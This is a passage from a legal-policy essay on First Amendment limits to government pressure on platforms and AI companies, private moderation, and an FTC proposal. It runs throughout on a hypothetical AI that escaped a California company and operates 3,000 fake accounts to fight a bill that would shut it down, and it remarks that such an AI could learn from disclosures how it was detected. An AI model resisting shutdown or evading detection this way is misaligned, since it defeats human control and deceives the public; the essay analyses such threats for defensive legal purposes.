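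Congress could strengthen the rule that every AI account needs an identifiable person responsible for it by requiring platforms to suspend accounts without one. An operator could not escape the law by changing what the account said, a feature that helped make the TikTok law content-neutral. Nobody can stop uncontrolled systems or answer for them, and Congress could cite that special characteristic to justify the law. Readers who claimed a right to hear the AI would get the reply that the D.C. Circuit gave TikTok's users, because anyone willing to stand behind the same arguments could still post them.

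The weak point would still be the burden on people who post anonymously. The Supreme Court accepted a similar burden in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, but that case concerned access to sexual material that states may keep from children, not political debate. The burden would be lighter if platforms first looked for signs of automation, such as thousands of accounts posting from the same servers, and asked for proof of an operator only after finding them. Platforms have that information and the government mostly does not, so officials would need the companies' help to act against the campaign.

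## Government pressure on platforms and AI companies: Murthy v. Missouri and after

A government official needs no new statute to call a platform, describe suspicious accounts and ask the company to look into them. The platform may then delete the accounts, and no judge reviews the request beforehand. Such a request could also lead a platform to remove speech that Congress has no power to ban. Lawyers call informal government pressure on a private company to suppress speech "jawboning". Under Supreme Court precedent, officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it.

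### The line between persuading and coercing

The precedent comes from a dispute over paperback books in Rhode Island. In 1956 the state created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth, which listed publications it considered unfit for readers under 18, including the novel *Peyton Place* and issues of *Playboy*. The commission could not seize books or prosecute anyone, but it sent notices to distributors. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35. The notices usually thanked the firm in advance for its cooperation and said that the police had the list and that the commission could recommend prosecution. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what Silverstein had done. Silverstein stopped filling orders and returned unsold copies to the publishers, although Rhode Island later conceded that several of the books were not legally obscene.

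Four publishers sued, and the state argued that it had only given advice. In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court found that the distributor, Silverstein, had not cooperated voluntarily, because people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The justices also let the publishers sue even though the notices had gone only to Silverstein, because a distributor that loses a few titles has little reason to go to court. Platforms likewise have little reason to sue over the loss of a few accounts.

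The Court again considered government pressure on private companies in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran the New York agency that regulates banks and insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights group, offered its members insurance through several companies the agency regulated. According to the NRA, Vullo met executives of Lloyd's of London in February 2018, two weeks after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. She allegedly raised technical violations unrelated to the NRA and said her agency would be less interested in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed. The justices held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation.

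The opinion endorses, as a useful guide, four factors that appeals courts weigh when they decide whether an official has crossed the line:

- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory power over the recipient
- whether the recipient took the message as a threat
- whether the message refers to adverse consequences

No single factor decides a case. Justice Sotomayor illustrated the second factor with a local group in New York that receives a strongly worded letter. The group would react differently to a letter from the federal prosecutor in Manhattan than to one from a school board in another state. A threat can be implicit, and a favor can be coercive too, since the Constitution does not distinguish between "comply or I'll prosecute" and "comply and I'll look the other way". The NRA's insurance programs had broken state law, and Vullo could punish those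 violations, but not as a means of punishing the NRA's advocacy. She could also condemn the NRA in public and urge companies to drop it.

In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), Justice Jackson wrote separately that a plaintiff must show a First Amendment violation as well as coercion (Hudson 2024). On that view, an official who coerces a platform into deleting an AI program's posts violates the First Amendment only if someone has a right to publish or read those posts, or if the company has a right to carry them.

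The NRA's victory did not bring it any money. The appeals court dismissed the suit in 2025, according to the references in an encyclopedia entry on *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. The court gave Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless the law was already clear when they acted.

### What officials said to the platforms

*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) concerned pressure on a much larger scale. During the 2020 election season and the COVID-19 pandemic, officials at several federal agencies talked regularly with social-media companies about false or misleading posts.

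White House aides pressed hardest, mainly on Facebook in 2021. Rob Flaherty, the director of digital strategy, sent the company an email with the subject line "You are hiding the ball". When Facebook demoted a video by the television host Tucker Carlson but would not remove it, he wrote that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". Another adviser told the company that the White House was considering its options. White House spokespeople publicly raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230, which platforms depend on.

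The other contacts were milder. Surgeon General Vivek Murthy published an advisory that urged platforms to change their recommendation algorithms. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) flagged example posts, but Facebook had approached the agency first, and platforms often asked it to check claims. The FBI warned of a possible Russian hack-and-leak operation before the 2020 election, and some companies then banned hacked material. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) forwarded other people's reports of false election claims, typically adding that it would not reward or punish a company for how it handled the reports.

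Missouri and Louisiana sued in May 2022. Three doctors who had questioned COVID policies joined them, as did Jim Hoft, who runs the news site The Gateway Pundit, and Jill Hines, a Louisiana health activist. On July 4, 2023, Judge Terry Doughty barred a long list of officials from urging platforms "in any manner" to remove protected speech. The order made exceptions for matters such as crime, national security and foreign attempts to influence elections, but Just Security's *Missouri v. Biden Raises More First Amendment Questions Than It Answers* calls it extremely broad.

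The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, narrowed the order but still barred officials from acting to "coerce or significantly encourage" platforms to suppress protected speech. The judges considered encouragement significant when the government exercised active and meaningful control over a company's decision. They found that the White House, the Surgeon General's office and the FBI had probably both coerced and encouraged the platforms, and that the CDC and CISA had only encouraged them.

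### The proof that *Murthy* requires

On June 26, 2024, the Supreme Court reversed 6–3, without deciding whether any of this pressure was unconstitutional. Justice Barrett's majority opinion held that none of the plaintiffs had standing. To get an order against future pressure, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict their posts because of something these officials did.

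The Court first examined past restrictions on the plaintiffs' speech as evidence of what was likely to happen in the future. A plaintiff has to show that a particular official pressured a particular platform about a particular topic, and that the platform then suppressed the plaintiff's own speech on that topic. Almost none of the plaintiffs could show this. One of the doctors pointed to restrictions on LinkedIn, but the record contained no evidence that the White House had contacted LinkedIn. Hoft complained that Twitter had removed a post from his brother's account, but Twitter did so under its rule against sharing intimate pictures without consent. Hines came closest, but Facebook had begun to limit the reach of her pages in October 2020, before the White House contacted the company.

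Barrett also gave weight to the platforms' own motives. Facebook had strengthened its COVID rules before White House officials began writing to it, and platforms sometimes told officials that a flagged post broke no rule. Judge Doughty had found otherwise, but Barrett wrote that many of his findings appeared to be clearly wrong. For instance, he had described a "streamlined process for censorship requests" at Twitter, but the record showed only that Twitter had told a White House official about a reporting portal after the official complained about an account impersonating President Biden's granddaughter.

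Even good evidence about the past would not have given the plaintiffs standing to seek an injunction. By the time Hines sued in August 2022, the White House was sending platforms few messages about COVID, and CISA had stopped forwarding reports. An injunction against the officials also would not have bound Facebook, which was still restricting Hines's posts in 2023 as the government wound down its pandemic work.

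Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, thought Hines had proved her case. He argued that platforms are easier to intimidate than newspapers because they depend on Section 230, fear antitrust suits and need American diplomats to help them with foreign regulators. His best evidence was a Facebook executive's internal explanation that the company had removed posts suggesting that the virus leaked from a laboratory because it was "under pressure from the administration and others to do more". Twitter's experience may have been different, since its former head of site integrity, Yoel Roth, disputes in the Knight Institute's *Getting the Facts Straight* that government pressure drove his decisions.

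Alito warned that a coercive campaign "carried out with enough sophistication" may now go unpunished. The comparison with *Bantam Books* supports him. Rhode Island's notices in that case listed the publishers' books by title, so the publishers could prove who had caused their losses. A social-media user rarely learns why a post vanished, and a careful official can apply pressure by phone. But the Fifth Circuit's approach carried the opposite risk, because almost any contact between an agency and a platform could have made the government responsible for the platform's later decisions, including ones the platform would have made anyway.

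The plaintiffs also claimed a right to listen to other users whom the platforms had silenced. Barrett called this theory "startlingly broad" because it would let every user sue over someone else's censorship. A listener needs a concrete, specific connection to the speaker. For example, the professors in *Mandel* had invited the man they wanted to hear, and consumers in a 1976 case wanted to know the prices of their own prescription drugs.

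*Murthy* left two large questions open. The justices expressly declined to say whether significant encouragement, without any threat, can make the government responsible for a company's decision. The Cato Institute's *Judge Blocks Jawboning* prefers a test based only on threats. One argument for that test is that platforms remove so much on their own that it is hard to tell which posts would have stayed up without official encouragement. The Knight Institute's *Jawboning as a Problem of Constitutional Evasion* (2023) defends the broader test because officials can also evade constitutional limits without threatening anyone. The other question concerns suits over past harm. Barrett noted that if the plaintiffs had asked for compensation, proof about their past restrictions would have been "the whole ball game". Seeking compensation from federal officials is mostly a theoretical option, however,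 because in 2022 the Court refused to allow damages suits against them for First Amendment retaliation.

### A case that plaintiffs are winning

Plaintiffs can meet the standard when officials pressure a company in public. Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group called "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland", where members reported the movements of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers. Another plaintiff made Eyes Up, an app on the same subject. The group and the app were both removed in October 2025, and Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that Facebook had removed the group after her department contacted the company. Rosado therefore knew which official had contacted which platform about which group.

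Judge Jorge Alonso granted a preliminary injunction in *Rosado v. Bondi* on April 17, 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. He found, according to the Miami Herald, that statements by Bondi and Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, were "intimations of a threat" even if they were not direct threats to prosecute. The U.S. District Court's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* bars officials from threatening Facebook over the group or demanding that it suppress the group. Calvert's *Online Speech and Jawboning Hypocrisy* (2026) notes that President Trump condemned this kind of pressure in an executive order on his first day back in office. The ruling is preliminary and comes from a single trial court, but it shows that *Murthy* did not make jawboning suits impossible.

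### The two consent decrees

The order Calvert mentions, Executive Order 14149, accused the Biden administration of coercing platforms into suppressing Americans' speech. The government's lawyers still formally represented the defendants in *Murthy*, but the new president agreed with the plaintiffs. Two of the doctors who had sued joined the government, Jay Bhattacharya as director of the National Institutes of Health and Martin Kulldorff in a post at the Department of Health and Human Services. The remaining parties settled on March 23, 2026, and Judge Doughty signed the settlement, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*.

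A second settlement followed in April, in a 2023 lawsuit against the State Department by Texas and two conservative news outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist. The suit concerned the department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda. The center had supported firms such as NewsGuard, which also rated American news sites and had given both outlets low scores. NewsGuard denied that any of the State Department's money had paid for those ratings. The plaintiffs replied that the center had promoted the firm, and no court decided whether that made the government responsible.

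The first column below comes from the *Consent Decree* of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana and the second from the *Consent Decree* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas.

| | *Missouri v. Biden* (the *Murthy* case), March 2026 | *Daily Wire v. State Department*, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bound | Surgeon General, CDC and CISA | State Department, its contractors and agents |
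| Main prohibition | Threatening to punish Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube unless they suppress posts; directing or vetoing their moderation decisions | Using, recommending or funding tools meant to suppress or fact-check protected speech |
| Speech covered | Protected posts by the three remaining individuals and by officials of the two states | Protected speech of all Americans and domestic news outlets |
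| Duration | Ten years | Until January 31, 2036 |
| Still allowed | Giving platforms information, calling posts false, investigating crimes and threats to national security | Criticizing speech, internal work on foreign threats, cooperation with foreign governments on those threats |
| Enforcement | 15 business days to fix a violation, then an order to withdraw the offending statement | Yearly compliance letters and a notice period of at least 60 business days before any court motion |

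The first decree covers very little. It does not bind the White House or the FBI, although Alito's account of coercion was mainly about the White House. Techdirt's *The Missouri v. Biden 'Settlement' Is A Fake Victory* argues that the paragraph on information-sharing permits what the Biden officials did. That is largely true of the CDC and CISA, but less true of the White House emails. The Brownstone Institute's *A Free Speech Victory, Sort of*, which sympathizes with the plaintiffs, also calls the government's concessions "decorative".

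Supporters describe the settlement differently. The Missouri Attorney General's Office's *Missouri Leads In First Amendment Victory* claims that the decree "acknowledges" that the Biden administration censored posts. Senator Eric Schmitt's office's *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026) goes further, claiming that the settlement "concludes" that it did. Neither claim is accurate. The decree reports what the plaintiffs alleged and quotes the president's executive order, and the parties agreed that it is neither evidence nor an admission of any allegation.

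DiResta (2026) makes this point about both settlements in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish* and adds that by 2026 the government side wanted to lose. She considers the Daily Wire decree more consequential because it makes any counter-propaganda work that might touch American speech harder. The Washington Post's editorial board praised the *Missouri* decree as an example that future litigants can use against the government. They may well quote it, but only the parties can enforce it. The Daily Wire implicitly concedes how narrow the *Missouri* terms are when it calls on Congress, in *After Daily Wire Legal Win, Americans Shouldn't Wonder Who's Silencing Them Online*, to extend them to all agencies and all Americans.

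### Capacity that no court took away

After June 2024, no court order stopped federal agencies from warning platforms about influence campaigns, but Congress and the second Trump administration removed much of the government's ability to do so.

Congress cut off the Global Engagement Center's funding in late 2024, and the State Department closed its successor office in April 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that month that the center "is dead. It will not return", The Western Journal reports. *Prompted by NCLA's Suit, State Dep't Comes Clean* (2025), from the New Civil Liberties Alliance, the law firm that represented the two news outlets, describes how the department dismantled what was left that September. All of this happened before the April 2026 decree.

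The government also cut back or closed other offices in 2025. In February, Attorney General Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, the bureau's main link to the platforms on foreign influence, in the same memo that limited charges against foreign agents. CISA put staff who had worked on election misinformation on leave that month. In August, the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on the problem.

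A later government could rebuild more easily where the obstacle is policy rather than law. A new attorney general could restore the FBI task force with another memo, and neither decree binds the FBI. CISA could resume sending reports immediately, as long as it threatened nobody. The State Department would need money from Congress and would have to work within the Daily Wire decree until 2036, though it could ask the court to change the terms if new technology made them interfere with its lawful work.

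The older offices looked for foreign governments, so they would not have been an ideal defense against the AI in the shutdown case. The Daily Wire decree's main exceptions for counter-propaganda tools also depend on a foreign threat, so they would not cover a system that escaped from a California company, although the department could still investigate it as a crime or a danger to national security. But the older offices had people who knew how to spot coordinated accounts and whom to call at each platform. The FBI, CISA and the State Department can all still pass on a warning, but they have fewer people to produce one.

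### Pressure on AI developers

Officials can jawbone an AI company as easily as a platform. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to OpenAI threatening to investigate it because ChatGPT had ranked Donald Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey had represented Missouri in *Murthy*, which challenged government pressure on platforms. FIRE's *Why we shouldn't let the government hit mute on AI speech* reports that he called ChatGPT's answer "objectively" wrong and treated it as a possible misrepresentation to consumers.

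Under the *Vullo* factors, Bailey's letter looks more coercive than most of the messages in *Murthy*. He had the power to investigate, he mentioned an investigation, and he objected to a political opinion. OpenAI would also have had standing without proving a chain of causation, since the letter threatened it directly. But Bailey never sued, and FIRE cites no evidence that OpenAI changed anything. A company may quietly adjust a model after such a letter, and users would find this even harder to detect than a deleted post, because ChatGPT already gives different answers to the same question and users aren't notified when an answer changes.

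The protection also depends on whether AI output is speech, which is disputed. FIRE argues that if judges decide it isn't, officials could simply order the answers they want and would not need to apply pressure. This is an important drawback of the views held by Salib and Crawford, because a rule that makes it easier to silence a hostile AI also makes it easier for an attorney general to change what a chatbot says about a president. At a September 2026 briefing held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center said government control of the viewpoints people encounter through chatbots was probably the largest First Amendment danger in the field, even though she thinks many AI design choices are not expressive.

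The federal government can also put pressure on AI companies less openly, as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A government may usually choose what it pays for, but in a 2013 case about groups that fight AIDS, the Supreme Court held that it may not use funding to control what recipients say outside the funded program. A developer that had to change its public chatbot to keep a contract would therefore have a good claim, while one that built a separate model for federal customers would have a weak one.

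States can also put pressure on companies through lawsuits. In August 2026 Meta settled with 47 states over harm to teenagers, agreeing to pay up to $17.1 billion and to limit what teenagers see. Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, calls the settlement jawboning, because a legislature could not have imposed some of its terms directly and Meta had warned of liability as high as $1.4 trillion. His comparison with *Vullo* is imperfect, because the states had filed real claims before a judge, while Vullo allegedly offered to overlook violations she had no interest in pursuing. Still, a similar settlement of Florida's suit against OpenAI could set rules for what ChatGPT tells people without any court deciding whether the state may make such rules.

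FIRE proposes the SMART Act, which would require federal officials to disclose their communications with online services, including chatbots, about content moderation. These disclosures would give future plaintiffs the names and dates that most of the *Murthy* plaintiffs lacked. The law would need an exception or a delay for active investigations. Otherwise, the AI in the shutdown case could learn from the disclosures which of its accounts the government had found.

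### An agency finds the accounts

Suppose CISA discovers that 3,000 accounts arguing against the shutdown bill post from the same few rented servers, and concludes that the AI runs them. Its lawyers could safely approve several steps:

- Send the platform the list of accounts and the technical evidence, and leave the decision to the company.
- Answer the platform's questions, as the CDC did for Facebook.
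- Tell the public that an AI system runs the accounts, and rebut its arguments.
- Ask a court for a warrant or an order when an account solicits a crime.

The legality of a request is less certain. If CISA asks the platform to apply its existing rule against fake accounts, the platform can refuse, and under a threat-based test the request is lawful. Under the Fifth Circuit's test, repeated requests could become significant encouragement if the agency began to control the company's decisions. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling but did not reject the test, so a careful agency would ask once, in writing, describe how the accounts behave rather than what they argue, and state that the company will face no consequences if it declines. The subject of the bill makes this care more important because officials who want the bill to pass have a motive to silence its opponents, and a judge would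 look for signs of that motive.

CISA may not hint that a platform will face an antitrust case, a change to Section 230 or the loss of a contract if it leaves the accounts up, and it may not offer to drop an unrelated inquiry if the platform removes them. Justice Jackson's point suggests a possible defense: if AI output is unprotected, a threat that removed only the AI's posts might not violate anyone's rights. An agency would be unwise to rely on this defense, because courts have not settled whether AI output is protected, platforms have their own right to decide what they carry, and a list of 3,000 accounts will probably include some run by real people.

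A person the agency listed by mistake would have a much stronger case than Hines did, because the list would name the account, the platform and the date, and the suspension would follow it. She would still need to show that the agency was likely to list her again and that it had pressured the platform, not just informed it. If the agency sent the list without a threat, she would probably lose in court and have to appeal to the platform.

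This assumes that the platform is willing to help. Most large platforms already forbid networks of fake accounts, so a well-documented tip would usually be enough. If a company ignored the tip, the agency could not lawfully pressure it into shutting the network down. The agency would need a law that imposed a duty on the platform, such as a duty to suspend automated accounts with no responsible person behind them. Officials could then lawfully threaten to enforce that duty, provided they enforced it equally against accounts that supported the bill.

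## Moderation by private companies

A platform can delete the 3,000 accounts on its own initiative without a statute or evidence that would satisfy a judge. It may do so because it dislikes bots or their arguments, or because its owner supports the shutdown bill. The First Amendment restrains governments, so it doesn't stop the company from removing the accounts. It also limits a government's power to make the company restore them, because choosing what to publish is itself a form of speech.

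### The right to refuse a message

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large social-media platforms could moderate posts. Officials in Texas believed the companies were silencing conservatives. The Texas law covered platforms with more than 50 million monthly users and barred them from removing, demoting or otherwise disfavoring posts because of the viewpoint expressed. Florida's law, among other things, barred platforms from demoting posts by or about political candidates. NetChoice and another trade group sued. One federal appeals court kept most of Florida's law on hold, while another sided with Texas, reasoning that content moderation is "not speech."

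In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court threw out both rulings without finally deciding whether either law was valid. NetChoice had challenged the laws as a whole, but the lower courts had considered only the best-known feeds, and nobody had worked out how the laws would apply to direct messages, Gmail's filters or Uber. Justice Kagan's majority opinion did explain why Texas's law would probably fail as applied to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage.

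Kagan relied on cases about forced hosting. In 1974 the Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticized. In 1986 it ruled that California could not make a utility include a consumer group's material in its billing envelopes. But the Court allowed requirements that a shopping mall admit people handing out leaflets and that law schools admit military recruiters, because neither host was expressing anything that the visitors would alter. Kagan likened the feeds to the newspaper because Facebook and YouTube write standards about which messages they disfavor, and they remove, label or demote posts accordingly. In one quarter of 2021 Facebook took down more than 25 million pieces of what it classed as hate speech. As with the Boston parade in *Hurley*, the companies kept their right to refuse some messages even though they carried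 nearly all others.

Texas said it wanted to correct the mix of opinions on the platforms. The majority held that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance", and that this aim would fail even intermediate scrutiny. Governments can still use other tools, such as competition law. In 1997 the Court let Congress require cable companies to carry local broadcasters, because the purpose was to keep those stations in business. The part of *Moody* about feeds is also open to challenge, because only five justices joined all of it and Justice Alito, writing for himself and two others, called it nonbinding.

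Even under the Texas law, a platform could have taken some action against the shutdown campaign. The state's lawyer told the justices that a company could remove a whole category of posts, such as everything about Al-Qaeda, as long as it treated both sides alike. A platform could therefore have deleted every AI-written post about the bill, but it would have to rely on *Moody* to delete only the posts that oppose the bill.

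*Moody* also limits what a government can do to help human speakers. If Congress ordered platforms to demote AI posts because they were drowning out people, that would be another attempt to rebalance debate, and the platforms could cite *Moody* against it. Congress would do better to rely on the objection to one operator posing as many people.

Laws that require platforms to explain removals could help AI-run accounts avoid detection. Florida requires a platform to give the user a "thorough rationale" within seven days and to describe how it became aware of the post. An AI running thousands of accounts could use these explanations to learn how it was caught. The appeals courts disagreed about whether such duties burden platforms too much, and the Supreme Court sent that question back to them.

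### Blocking and recommending

*Moody* expressly did not address feeds that respond only to what users do online, "without any regard to independent content standards". Justice Barrett suggested in her separate opinion that the First Amendment might apply differently to such feeds. A challenge to a California law, SB 976, later brought the question before a court. The law bars platforms from showing users they know to be minors a feed selected using information about the user or the user's device, unless a parent consents. With consent, the default limit is one hour a day.

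Meta, TikTok and Google challenged these rules. On August 5, 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block them in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*. He divided the making of a feed into two stages. In the first, a platform applies its written standards to decide which posts are eligible and which to demote or label. In the second, prediction models estimate how likely a particular user is to like a post, comment on it or watch a video to the end, and software combines the estimates into a score. He considered the first stage expressive because people had judged that some content was bad. He considered the second "merely a mirror" of the user's interests, since a platform that shows someone cat videos does not express a view about cats.

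The companies replied that their employees had designed the models and chosen their goals. Davila answered that a decision to maximize engagement conveys no message, however many people work on it. The companies also invoked users' right to receive information, but Davila pointed out that minors could still search for anything the feed no longer showed them.

Davila wrote that laws restricting a platform's power to "exclude, label, or demote" content it disfavors clearly raise First Amendment concerns. So the protection for demoting AI posts would depend on how a platform does it:

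| What the platform does | Likely treatment under Davila's reasoning |
|---|---|
| Applies a written rule that demotes or labels AI-made political posts for every user | Protected editorial choice |
| Shows a user fewer AI posts because that user tends to skip them | Personalization, which is not protected expression |
| Combines both in one ranking system | The rule stays protected, but it does not make the whole feed expressive |
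| Tells an AI tool to demote "manipulative" posts and lets it decide what that means | Unsettled, because of Barrett's question about who made the choice |

A platform that wants the strongest protection should therefore write the rule down and apply it to everyone. But the ruling may be more useful to governments. If personalized recommendation is not the platform's speech, a legislature could try to forbid platforms from recommending posts by automated accounts with no responsible person behind them, while leaving those posts up and searchable. Readers could still find the posts, which is the answer Davila gave the minors. No court has accepted such a law for adults or for political posts, and it would still have to survive objections from people whose accounts it wrongly covered.

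In *Moody*, Justice Kagan suggested that delivering direct messages may involve too little editorial choice to count as expression. If so, a company would have a weaker constitutional objection to a law on automated messaging, and also to a law that forced it to deliver an AI's messages.

The ruling is preliminary, and the companies have appealed. Later in August, Davila declined to suspend the law during the appeal (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). EPIC (2026), a privacy group that filed a brief supporting California, welcomed the decision and described engagement-maximizing features as a "content-agnostic" choice. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), objects that Davila built a rule on a footnote that left the issue open. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown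 Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, argues that the law makes it harder for minors to find lawful content efficiently.

The critics have a reasonable case. A bookseller who says "you would enjoy this" is surely speaking, even if the advice is based on the customer's last purchase. Davila would answer that the bookseller has some idea of what is in the book, whereas the models score a post without understanding it. That distinction will be harder to maintain as companies use language models that process what a post says.

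### What AI developers restrict by choice

AI developers can act earlier than platforms, before anyone posts a message. The ACLU (2026) compares their rules with content moderation and cites OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Under the December 2025 version, ChatGPT should not contribute to extremist agendas that promote violence and should answer factual questions from reliable sources. If the comparison holds, *Moody* protects these choices too. However, a developer's right to shape its model's answers depends partly on whether those answers are speech, which is unsettled, while a platform has the right to remove AI posts either way.

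OpenAI once treated persuasion as a risk that could delay a model's release. Its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. A model as effective as a "country-wide change agent" would have been rated High, and OpenAI committed not to deploy a model with that rating unless safeguards lowered it. In 2024, it rated GPT-4o Medium for persuasion.

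In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories of its Preparedness Framework. The revised framework covers dangers that are, among other things, measurable, severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion fits those criteria badly, since it usually works slowly and other people can answer it. OpenAI said it would handle the risk through its Model Spec, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. This approach is defensible for ordinary propaganda but less convincing for an AI that needs to persuade only one technician, because the harm could be quick and hard to reverse.

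The Model Spec has allowed persuasive political content written for a broad audience and forbidden content that exploits the characteristics of particular people or groups. This distinction is also questionable, because tailoring added almost nothing to persuasiveness in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, so the rule forbids the less effective technique.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability levels that trigger extra precautions. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, in ways reasonably expected to cause severe harm. A system that manipulates people for its own ends fits better under the framework's separate provisions on misalignment.

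Developers also shut down campaigns that use their services. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and that none had gained a meaningfully larger audience through its tools. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that had used its model Claude to run more than 100 social-media personas. The operators used Claude to write comments and to decide when each account should comment, like or share. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

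Anthropic's case closely resembles the shutdown campaign, except that paying customers set the operation's goals. Anthropic could stop the operation because the operators needed its servers, and it could look for misuse in its own records. Such reports are poor evidence of how many campaigns go undetected, since a company can report only the ones it finds.

### The FTC's proposal on steering

Federal consumer law may limit how far developers can restrict their models. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns that a company may deceive consumers if it steers a model's output away from what they reasonably expect. That could violate Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices, even if the company was trying to obey a state law. A company may avoid a violation by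 making clear that it puts other objectives ahead of those its users asked for or would expect.

After President Trump ordered a statement on state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs", the FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to request comments and singled out Colorado's AI law. The comment period closed on July 31. Rozen and Godoy (2026) report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that even training chatbots to avoid discriminatory answers might break the law. A policy statement is normally an agency's least binding form of guidance (BCLP, *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, 2026), but companies will read it as a sign of whom the agency may sue.

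The passages of the proposal that its critics quote do not mention rules against persuasion, but the proposal's logic could extend to them. According to the ACLU, the FTC accepts that consumers don't expect output that the First Amendment clearly doesn't protect. A developer can therefore block fraud or solicitation with little risk. This exception doesn't cover lawful political persuasion, which a government can't ban but a developer may want to limit. When a model openly refuses to write a tailored political message, users can see the limit, so the risk is greater for a company that trains its model to argue less effectively without telling anyone.

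Disclosing something in a long policy document might not be enough. The ACLU quotes the FTC's warning that disclosures could not be "hidden away" and would have to change what consumers expect. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026) suggests that companies check whether they explain when a system puts other objectives ahead of accuracy.

Critics mainly object that the FTC is doing what Texas tried to do. The ACLU argues that enforcement against "undisclosed ideological objectives" would punish editorial choices, and that requiring companies to disclose those choices would compel speech on contested subjects. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) write in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". The comparison with Texas is imperfect because the FTC would let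 a company keep a slant that it disclosed, but officials would still have to decide which answers are slanted.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) makes a narrower objection that may be harder to answer. Deception requires a misleading representation, omission or practice that matters to the consumer's decision. Major developers don't promise perfect accuracy, and their terms warn users to expect mistakes. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%". ICLE also doubts that the FTC Act overrides state AI laws, because it knows of no state AI law that a company couldn't obey while also obeying the Act.

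The proposal has some support. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if it pursues objectives they would not expect, but thinks other parts of the statement depart from the agency's usual analysis. The Cato Institute shares the concern about state laws and urges the FTC to use its own power sparingly.

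The sound part of the theory would help if a company advertised a neutral assistant and secretly had it argue against the shutdown bill, because the FTC could point to a specific false claim about a product. If the model developed that aim on its own, the company would not have steered it, and the FTC would face the same difficulty Florida does under its statute.

### Private chokepoints as a defense

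Unlike governments, private companies can act on suspicion, apply a rule to lawful speech and change that rule the same afternoon. They also hold most of the evidence. The best first defense against the shutdown campaign is a platform that enforces its ban on networks of fake accounts.

American constitutional law allows companies to moderate but does not require them to. Companies also make different choices, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did about persuasion within six months of each other. An AI can move its accounts to the service with the weakest enforcement. This only partly weakens moderation as a defense, because an audience does not move as easily as an account, and a campaign confined to a small, lax site would reach few legislators.

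Companies can also reverse their own moderation policies. In January 2025, shortly before a new president who had attacked the company took office, Meta announced that it would end its third-party fact-checking program in the United States. A change of owner or a hint from an official could likewise lead a platform to drop a rule about bots, and users would have no constitutional claim to get the rule back. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers harmful manipulation, gives some developers another reason to keep testing, but it doesn't govern what an American platform removes.

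Developers can do little to moderate the use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They can train the models to refuse certain requests, but users can often remove that training, and no company monitors the conversations afterwards. Platforms then have to identify a campaign by how its accounts behave, without the developer's records.

Moderation by private companies is least reliable when the persuader is the company's own system. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's instructions. The same company owned both the chatbot and the platform, so there was no separate company to moderate Grok's replies. X's rules against fake accounts did not help either, because Grok was posting from its official account.

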